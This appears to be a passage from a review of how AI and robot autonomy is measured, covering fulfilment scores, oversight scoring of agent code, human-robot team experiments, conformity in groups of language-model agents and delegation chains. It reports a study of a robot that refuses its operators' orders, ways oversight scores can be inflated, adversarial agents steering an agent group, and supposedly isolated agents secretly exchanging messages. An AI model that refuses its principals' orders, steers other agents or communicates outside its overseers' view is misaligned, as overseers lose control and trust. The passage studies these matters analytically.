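If the sets are finite, an evaluator can measure their sizes by counting the trajectories in each. Otherwise, the evaluator can use another measure, such as probability.

In an example from Goodrich and colleagues, a thermostat runs an air conditioner and must cool a room to a chosen temperature within 20 minutes. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, every trajectory succeeds and fulfilment is 1. They conclude that the thermostat is autonomous in the sense that it needs no human input. But its behaviour potential is small because it can only switch the air conditioner on and off.

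They also simulated a robot crossing a 17-by-17 grid, from the lower left corner to the upper right, through narrow gaps around a wall. The robot moved in its intended direction with probability ρ and otherwise slipped in one of the other three. It received a reward for arriving and a penalty for moving into a wall. Its program maximised the expected total, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

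With ρ at 0.4, γ at 0.9 and a limit of 40 steps, none of 50 runs reached the goal, so fulfilment was 0. The robot stayed near the start because the distant reward wasn't worth the risk of hitting a wall in the gaps. With ρ at 0.9, γ at 0.999 and 60 steps, all 50 runs succeeded and fulfilment was 1. Both programs were optimal for their rewards, which shows that an agent can do what its designer rewarded and still have no fulfilment.

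Fulfilment measures self-sufficiency but not self-directedness. Goodrich and colleagues reply that self-directedness must also take the form of a program that selects goals, and that their measures apply to that program too. But scoring how well a program selects goals requires a standard for which selections count as successful. If the designer supplies that standard, a high score shows only that the agent chooses the goals the designer wanted.

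They define a robot's *level* of autonomy separately. Robot 1 has a higher level than robot 2 if it succeeds in every case where robot 2 does and in at least one more:

level(R₁) > level(R₂) exactly when SP(R₁) ⊃ SP(R₂)

To illustrate this, they ran three programs through the same 50 trials on a slippery grid. One program, designed for exactly that amount of slipping but with a low discount factor, reached the goal only twice, and in one of those trials the other two programs failed. So the most successful program doesn't have a higher level of autonomy than this one, even though its fulfilment is much greater. A single lucky run is enough to prevent one program from ranking above another, which makes the definition fragile wherever chance plays a large part.

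### Raising fulfilment by trivial means

The obvious way to raise a ratio is to shrink its denominator. Suppose the gate is open and the delivery robot can choose among eight routes to the harbour, six of which get it there in time. Counting each route once, its fulfilment is 6/8, or 0.75. If an engineer deletes the two failing routes, its fulfilment rises to 6/6, or 1. If the engineer then deletes five of the six good routes, its fulfilment is still 1, so the robot scores higher with one route than it did with eight.

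Deleting the failing routes does make the robot better at delivering parcels, but it gives the robot no new way of reaching the harbour and leaves it with less choice. The definition of levels partly guards against this problem. Deleting the two bad routes leaves the success potential unchanged, so the robot's level doesn't rise, and deleting five good routes lowers it. Reports of fulfilment should therefore include the success potential.

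Deletion also doesn't always work. If the robot always gets stuck when it sets out with a low battery, programming it to stay in the depot only replaces one failing trajectory with another, in which it sits still until time runs out. The benefit of deletion depends on the measure too. If the robot takes the two bad routes on only one trip in 100, its fulfilment under a probability measure is already 0.99, so deleting them gains almost nothing.

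An outside controller can raise the robot's estimated fulfilment without changing its program. Suppose the robot would succeed from 80 of 100 starting states and fail from the other 20, and the dispatcher never sends it out in those 20. Its fulfilment is still 0.8 by the strict definition, because the behaviour potential includes trajectories from every state, even states that never occur. But an estimate based only on the robot's actual trips would be 80/80, or 1. The grid-world runs that give fulfilments of 0 and 1 have a similar limitation, because they all start in the same corner.

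Goodrich and colleagues recognize that starting states matter. They define a separate success potential for chosen starting states, and they say the failing trajectories show how often a robot would fail if nobody controlled its initial conditions. In practice, though, a robot can get a perfect score because of when its dispatcher chooses to send it out. The more carefully the dispatcher chooses, the more autonomous the robot will seem to someone who looks only at its record.

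Easier conditions also increase fulfilment. The grid-world robots had higher fulfilment with 60 steps than with 40, and a thermostat meant to keep a room cool does very well in winter because the weather is already cold.

### Adding other agents

Fulfilment describes one agent, but Goodrich and colleagues extend the approach to groups. Synergy is the set of behaviours that two groups, G and H, have together but that neither has separately:

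synergy = BP(G ∪ H) \ (BP(G) ∪ BP(H))

The backslash means "without". If two robots can push a fallen tree off the road and neither could move it alone, the trajectories in which they push it are synergy. Interference is the set of behaviours that G loses when H joins it:

interference = BP(G) \ BP(G ∪ H)

For example, a second robot might block the only alley that leads to the first one's goal.

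They illustrate both ideas with 1,800 simulated searches by swarms of 50, 100 or 200 robots. A robot that found the goal told its seven nearest neighbours, who could pass the news on. In an open space, about 45 per cent of the robots in a swarm of 50 reached the goal, and larger swarms did better. With many obstacles, larger swarms did worse, and the share of robots that arrived fell from about 20 per cent in a swarm of 50 to only a few per cent in a swarm of 200.

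Goodrich and colleagues attribute the first result to synergy and the second to interference, but the set-up leaves room for doubt about both. They enlarged the goal area to fit bigger swarms, which also made the goal easier to find. They also set the number of obstacles as a percentage of the number of robots, so at 20 per cent, a swarm of 50 faced 10 obstacles and a swarm of 200 faced 40 in a space of the same size. The extra obstacles could explain much of the drop without any interference from the extra robots.

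Goodrich and colleagues say that a person who helps a robot augments it. The help increases the robot's success potential, so its level of autonomy rises. Helping takes the person's time and attention, which may reduce what they can achieve elsewhere. The trade-off is between the robot's achievements and the person's, rather than between control and autonomy. A dispatcher who takes the controls to steer a robot past a difficult junction raises its level of autonomy by this definition, whereas its degree of autonomy by Barber and Martin's definition would fall.

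### When the dispatcher takes over the route

The delivery robot example shows how much the measures can disagree about the same event. Suppose the robot normally takes the quickest of its eight routes to the harbour but occasionally picks another at random. Six of the routes get it there in time. Then the dispatcher, who knows which six, starts choosing the route, and the robot waits in the depot until it receives one.

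| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share in deciding how to reach the harbour | 1 | 0 |
| Share in deciding how to avoid pedestrians on the way | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomy with regard to the route | Yes | No, unless a random draw can still override the dispatcher |
| Fulfilment without help, gate locked | 0 | 0 |
| Fulfilment without help, gate open | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fulfilment with the dispatcher's directions, gate open | Not applicable | 1 |

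According to these measures, the takeover has either removed the robot's autonomy, left it unchanged or increased it. The robot's share in the decision falls from 1 to 0 for the harbour, and the information measure for the route similarly falls from 3 bits to 0. The robot's share stays at 1 for avoiding pedestrians, because the dispatcher has no say in that.

Fulfilment is harder to interpret. While the gate is locked, the robot can't reach the harbour alone because it lacks the code, so its unaided score is 0 whoever picks the route and doesn't reflect the change in control. Opening the gate raises the score to 0.75 before the takeover, although the robot has no more control over its route than it did when the gate was locked. After the takeover, the score is 0 even with the gate open, because the robot is waiting for orders. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show whether the robot isn't allowed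 to choose its route or can't get through the gate.

With the dispatcher's directions, fulfilment rises to 1 because the dispatcher avoids the two bad routes. A worse dispatcher who used four routes, two of which failed, would lower it to 0.5. The measure therefore has no built-in trade-off between control and fulfilment, and control can raise or lower fulfilment depending on how good the controller is.

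The scores in the table would all be the same if the robot had asked the dispatcher to take over. Schillo and Fischer's taxonomy could at least record whether the robot was free to end the arrangement.

### Measures for language-model agents

Measures for agents built on language models mostly concern how much a person oversees the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the orchestration code, the software used to run an AI system, for impact and oversight. They try the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on some applications. Existing assessments mostly test an agent while it is running. Scoring the code does not require running the agent, which is an advantage if the agent could do damage during a test.

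Oversight is one of the things scored, so more oversight lowers the autonomy score by definition. An inspector also can't tell from the code whether a user approves the agent's requests without considering them. If so, removing the approval step would raise the agent's autonomy score, even though the user wasn't deciding anything before. When the program pauses for its user, the inspector has to work out whether it needs permission or only a password, because counting both as oversight would confuse the user's control over the agent with the agent's dependence on the user.

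Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analyses millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and its public programming interface to find out how much autonomy people grant to agents and how this changes with experience. Unlike code, usage records can show when a user approves everything.

A researcher measuring autonomy from records needs a proxy for it, and the obvious ones are easy to inflate. One is how long an agent works before somebody interrupts it, which would also increase if the computer were slower or the user stepped away. Another is the share of actions that users approve in advance. This is better evidence of what users have accepted, but it doesn't show whether the agent has accepted anything.

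A personal blog post from December 2025, *Formalizing Autonomy and Complexity in Agentic Systems*, offers an explicit formula. It averages two scores:

A = 0.5 × (1 − s)(1 − i) + 0.5 × (0.4p + 0.2o + 0.4g)

Here s is how specific the agent's context is, and i is how often a person intervenes. In the second score, p reflects how elaborate the schema for the agent's task is, o reflects how varied the agent's output is, and g rises with the number of environments it can operate in. All five lie between 0 and 1.

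The post's example is a tool that suggests the next line of code. The context is very specific (s = 0.85), and the programmer accepts or rejects nearly every suggestion (i = 0.95). With p and o both at 0.1 and g at about 0.18 for a single environment, the tool scores about 0.07.

If the programmer stopped intervening, the score would double to about 0.14. The formula therefore assumes a trade-off between intervention and autonomy, though a mild one for this tool. Connecting the tool to more environments has a much larger effect. The formula for g is 1 − e^(−n/5), where n is the number of environments, so 20 environments would raise g to about 0.98 and the score to about 0.23. The score would more than triple even if the programmer still approved or rejected nearly every line and the tool did nothing in the other 19 environments.

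Feng and colleagues, who define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates to developers. Other developers, and even other agents, could then check how a system is likely to behave before working with it. Certificates would make it a bigger problem that scores are easy to change, since a developer who wanted a reassuring certificate might lower an agent's level by adding approval requests that nobody reads.

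### What the measures leave out

The proposals that give a definite score or classification compare as follows.

| Measure | Is a trade-off built in? | Does acceptance matter? | Is dependence separate from control? | A trivial way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the decision | Yes for orders, no for roadblocks or lies | No | Yes, it leaves dependence out | Sole say over a choice with one option |
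| Ratio of performance alone to performance with another party | No | No | No | Find the agent a worse partner |
| Autonomy with regard to an attribute | Only in that full predictability rules it out | No | Leaves both out | Add a rare random choice |
| Eight kinds of autonomy | Yes for authority | It assumes acceptance but records whether the agent can leave | Yes, as separate entries | Add an exit nobody can afford |
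| Fulfilment | No | No | No | Delete failing alternatives or allow more time |
| Code inspection | Yes for oversight | No | Only if the inspector separates them | Remove an approval step nobody reads |
| The blog post's formula | Yes for intervention | No | No | Connect environments the agent never uses |

Most of the measures don't capture whether an agent accepted control, because they describe an agent at one moment or one run at a time. Whether a courier accepted control depends on what happened beforehand, what would have happened if the courier had refused, and whether the courier can still leave, so a measure would need all of this as input. Dependence networks could show what alternatives the courier had, and the logic of propositional control could show what each party can bring about, but neither records why the courier agreed.

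The scores also describe only the agent under control. Finding out whether its autonomy trades off against the dispatcher's control requires measuring that control separately. One way is to draw a destination at random for each trip, have the dispatcher try to send the robot there, and count how often it arrives. Suppose it arrives on 90 trips in 100 when the dispatcher picks the route, and on 95 when the robot picks it. Letting the robot pick would then increase both its autonomy over its route and the dispatcher's control over where it ends up.

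## What more autonomy does in teams and groups of agents

A robot that picks its own route may deliver more parcels to the right place, but this depends on how well the robot and the dispatcher work together. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tested what happens to a team when a machine gets more autonomy but no better way to work with its partner.

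### A game with coloured blocks

Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played a computer game with a software agent. Each pair had to search nine rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. The players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room it was in. The agent remembered every room it had visited and never made a mistake, so flaws in the agent could not explain a poor result.

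Every student played once at each of four levels of agent autonomy.

| Level | What the person orders | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single steps, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Several steps at once, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing, but it needs orders less often |
| 3 | Finding a colour or delivering it | Which rooms to search |
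| 4 | Achieving the goal (a single order) | Which rooms to search, which block to fetch and when to deliver it |

Johnson and his co-authors expected the agent to become less of a burden as its autonomy rose, but also more opaque, making it harder for the person to know what it was doing and would do next. They therefore predicted that teams would do best below level 4. They deliberately gave the agent no way to coordinate with its partner except to report when it had finished a task.

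As predicted, when the agent had more autonomy, the students gave fewer orders and found it less demanding, but they also felt less aware of what it was doing.

The evidence on speed is much weaker. Average completion times fell at first and rose again at level 4, but the differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from one game to the next, while a typical mistake added perhaps 30. Johnson and colleagues point out that 20 students, or 83 per cent, were not fastest at level 4. With four levels, we would expect 18 students, or 75 per cent, by chance alone, and chance would produce 20 or more about one time in four.

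The person and the agent made the error of carrying blocks of the same colour at the same time almost only at level 4, where the agent also most often blocked the person's way into a room. The agent was idle less as its autonomy rose, but the teams did about the same amount of work.

The students liked level 3 best. Asked which team had performed best, 63 per cent chose level 3 and 17 per cent chose level 4. One student described level 3 as "automatic, but still have control". At that level the person chose the colour and the agent chose where to look. At level 4 the agent also chose the colour, and the person had to guess which one.

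An agent that announced "I'm getting the red block" might have avoided most of the duplication. No student played with such an agent, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the agent's autonomy from those of its silence.

### Coactive design

The method that Johnson and his co-authors recommend, coactive design, starts from what partners need from each other and uses this to decide how a machine's autonomy should work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, set three requirements, which apply to people as well as machines:

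- *Observability*: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's situation. For example, a robot shows the dispatcher where it is and how much charge it has left.
- *Predictability*: each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. A robot that always waits at a closed gate is easier to work with than one that sometimes wanders off.
- *Directability*: each party can influence what the other does, by anything from an order to a warning. A robot can direct a dispatcher too, by asking for the gate code.

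The aim is to have enough of each, not as much as possible, since a dispatcher who gets messages every time a robot reaches a street corner will soon stop reading them. In an earlier paper, also called *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues stress that help requires matching abilities on both sides. A dispatcher who knows that a road has flooded can help a robot only if the robot's navigation program accepts advice.

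To apply the method, a designer lists the steps of a job and what each step requires. For every step, the designer marks how reliably each party could do it and whether the other could help. The designer then chooses which kinds of help to support, builds that support, and checks whether it has disrupted anything else.

Johnson's team used the method in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through tasks such as attaching a hose to a tap. The team tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and having the robot replay it. This often failed, because the robot couldn't detect whether it had gripped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Playing the recording one step at a time let the operator see a failure coming, but not fix it. The version that worked let the operator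 change, repeat or skip any step.

In five runs of the hose task, the robot used 50 of these recorded scripts. Half ran without intervention, and the team recovered from the eight that failed. This supports complementarity, because the operator's control made the robot's automatic behaviour more useful. The operator could also control single joints in the robot's arm directly. Only 1 per cent of arm commands were of this kind, but the team says it would have failed three of the five runs without them.

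The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is a good result for the system but weaker evidence for coactive design, because the teams differed in their people and software, and nobody entered the same robot and operator without coactive design.

### A robot that stops obeying

Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, gave a robot the freedom to refuse orders. Ten students imagined they were exploring a planet. They searched a room for boxes of a certain colour and solved the multiplication problem inside each one, which stood for measuring a rock. Meanwhile, they directed a simulated robot by voice to a place with a strong enough signal to send the results to a spacecraft. The mission failed if nothing was sent within four minutes.

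In one mode, the robot did only what the student told it. In the other, it weighed three goals: obeying orders, finding a good signal and sending the data. It gave each goal a priority, calculated as

priority = importance × urgency

The urgency of obeying stayed constant, while the urgency of the other two goals rose as time ran out. After 150 seconds the robot would start looking for a signal unprompted, and after 195 seconds it would start the transmission. From then on it might refuse an order that got in the way. It announced each change of goal and explained its refusals.

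Every student did three runs in each mode.

| Average per student | Robot only obeys | Robot can act on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Orders given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The rise in transmissions is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also to be expected, since the robot now kept track of the time for people who were busy doing sums. Schermerhorn and Scheutz suggest that the students also had more attention for the sums, but the improvement in correct answers was only marginally significant (p = .08). That figure appears to be from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .17.

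Nine of the ten students gave at least one order that the robot refused. Even so, their ratings of whether the robot seemed to disobey were almost the same in the two modes, at 4.6 and 4.7 out of 9. They also thought the robot acted more like a member of the team when it had more freedom.

Autonomy may have worked here because the robot explained itself, whereas the agent in the block game kept quiet, but the tasks also differed. Both players in the block game could fetch any block, so they could easily duplicate each other's work. On the imaginary planet, only the person could measure rocks and only the robot could transmit, so neither could duplicate the other's work.

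The experiment shows that a robot with some freedom can serve a goal fixed in advance. It does not establish that more autonomy for the machine gives the person more control, because the researchers had chosen the goal and built the robot to pursue it. If a student had decided to skip the transmission and do more sums, the robot would still have searched for a signal. To find out whether people gained control, the researchers would have had to give different students different goals and see whether the same robot helped each of them.

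Both experiments used small groups of students, short simulated tasks and machines that acted competently on their own initiative. Neither experiment can show how people would respond to a robot that refuses an order and turns out to be wrong. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to test this kind of "incompetent autonomy" next.

### Controlling every member

A firm with forty delivery robots mostly cares about how the fleet performs, such as whether all the parcels arrive by evening. Controlling each robot doesn't guarantee that they will, because robots can help or hinder one another, which Goodrich and colleagues define as synergy and interference.

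In *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021) show this with two trains that approach a single-track tunnel from opposite ends. If both go, they crash. A designer has given each train a rule to follow. The trains signal to each other how urgent their journeys are, and the more urgent one goes first. If they are equally urgent, train 1 goes first.

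The logic contains formulas of the form ⟨A⟩ψ, which means that the agents in group A bring about ψ by following their rules, whatever everyone else does. For the trains:

- ⟨train 1⟩ (both get through) is false
- ⟨train 2⟩ (both get through) is false
- ⟨train 1, train 2⟩ (both get through) is true

A designer who controls only one train can't guarantee safe passage, because the other might break its rule and enter the tunnel at the wrong time.

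Controlling both trains isn't always enough either. Suppose the designer changes the first train's rule so that it goes first only if its journey is strictly more urgent. When the journeys are equally urgent, both trains now wait for ever. Both trains follow their rules, but the designer still doesn't get the intended result. The trains could have got through with other rules, so the fault lies in how these two rules combine.

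This is a limit on the designer's foresight rather than on control. The model is deterministic, so the rules, the starting state and the information the trains exchange determine what happens. A designer who checked the case of equal urgency would find the deadlock and could fix it by changing one rule.

But checking gets much harder as a group grows. If each of ten robots can be in any of 20 places, the fleet has about 10 trillion possible arrangements. Finding out which members are responsible for a result is harder still. Luo and colleagues look for the smallest group that guarantees the result and takes no information from outsiders. In the worst case, they have to check every possible subgroup, and forty robots have about a trillion. To reduce the work, they draw a dependence graph, with an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second takes information from the first. The designer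 can then study a group separately if no arrow enters it from outside.

### Groups of language-model agents

The trains follow fixed rules, but agents built on language models also respond to what other agents say. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same model. At each step, they told one randomly chosen agent which of two opinions all the others held, then asked which one it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The team repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

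They describe the state of a group by m, the number of agents that hold the first opinion minus the number that hold the second, divided by the size of the group. If everyone holds the first opinion, m is 1, and if everyone holds the second, m is −1. For almost all the models and opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

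Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own leaning, positive if they favour the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion about 60 per cent of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if 45 of the 50 agents start with the second opinion, m is −0.8 and an agent chooses the first only about 6 per cent of the time. That is less than the 10 per cent of agents who already hold it, so its support shrinks further and the group stays with the opinion its members lean against. A stronger leaning, with h at 0.5, raises the 6 per cent to about 23 per cent, and the group gradually moves to the first opinion.

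The simulated groups behaved the same way. With Google's model Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. Groups could get stuck like this on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60 per cent with Gemini and 30 per cent with ChatGPT. This didn't happen with Gemma on renewable energy and fossil fuels, or with Llama 3.1 8B on the gender question.

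An outsider can exploit this. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported the second opinion on the gender question to a group of 50 ordinary agents, then removed them. The group switched to that opinion and didn't switch back. So a developer who gives every agent a leaning may still not control what the group says, and an outsider can steer the group without controlling any of its original members. Thirty-five is a lot to add to a group of 50, though the paper refers to "small numbers" of adversarial agents. On the energy question, adding even 225 had no lasting effect.

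"Misaligned" is also a strong word for these results. The agents only stated opinions, and a group counted as misaligned if it ended up on the opposite side from the one it would have reached after an even start, whether or not that side was harmful.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a similar gap between individuals and groups when agents do have a memory. Groups of 24 agents had to agree on one of two words, and the experiment covered 11 word pairs and four language models. Llama groups settled on the same word for a given pair almost every time, while GPT groups showed only mild collective effects. A simple model in which every agent has a fixed leaning made its best predictions for Phi groups, but was still badly wrong for five of the 11 pairs.

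Giving each agent better instructions doesn't reliably solve the problem. Across 1,584 simulations with three models in 16 languages, *Alignment Backfire* (2026) found that safety instructions to individual agents had no uniform effect on the group. The instructions reduced visible harm in English but backfired in Japanese with Llama. Agents told to think as individuals in order to correct a group became the largest source of the problems they were supposed to fix.

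These studies show that tests of single agents are a poor guide to what a group will do. None of them varied how much freedom the agents had, so they don't show whether autonomy and control are complementary in groups.

Designers can also be wrong about which agents influence one another, because a dependence graph includes only the channels its author knows about. In August 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

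### Chains of delegation

Control can also weaken when one agent passes a task to another. Suppose a dispatcher picks one of four destinations, which is a choice of 2 bits, and tells a scheduling program, which then instructs a robot. If the robot learns about the dispatcher's choice only from the program, then

I(dispatcher; robot) ≤ I(dispatcher; program)

where I is the mutual information between the dispatcher's choice and what the program passes on or where the robot goes. The robot can't recover anything the program left out. If the program says only "north" or "south", at most 1 of the 2 bits reaches the robot, and something else has to settle the rest.

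A chain that passes everything on loses nothing, but mistakes add up. If each of five links gets the instruction right 95 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent and never cancel out, the right instruction reaches the end about 77 per cent of the time. If the dispatcher gets feedback on where the robot is heading and can resend the order once if it is going the wrong way, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. Resending doesn't help if the mistakes come from a program that always misreads "harbour" as "harbour office".

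These figures come from arithmetic rather than experiments. None of the studies of teams and groups above measured how much of an instruction was preserved as it passed down a chain.

Delegation can also create new needs for control. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who depends on a guide dog to find the way, and so also needs to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a dispatcher who can't keep track of forty robots may hand them to a scheduling program, and then need a way to check and correct that program. If the dispatcher gives that job to a second program, somebody has to check the second program too.

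Cancelling an order is harder than giving one, because the cancellation has to reach every agent that has already passed part of the task on. A robot at the end of the chain may not know that the dispatcher has cancelled the order. A halt button wired directly to every robot bypasses the chain, as long as the dispatcher can tell which robots are working on the cancelled order.
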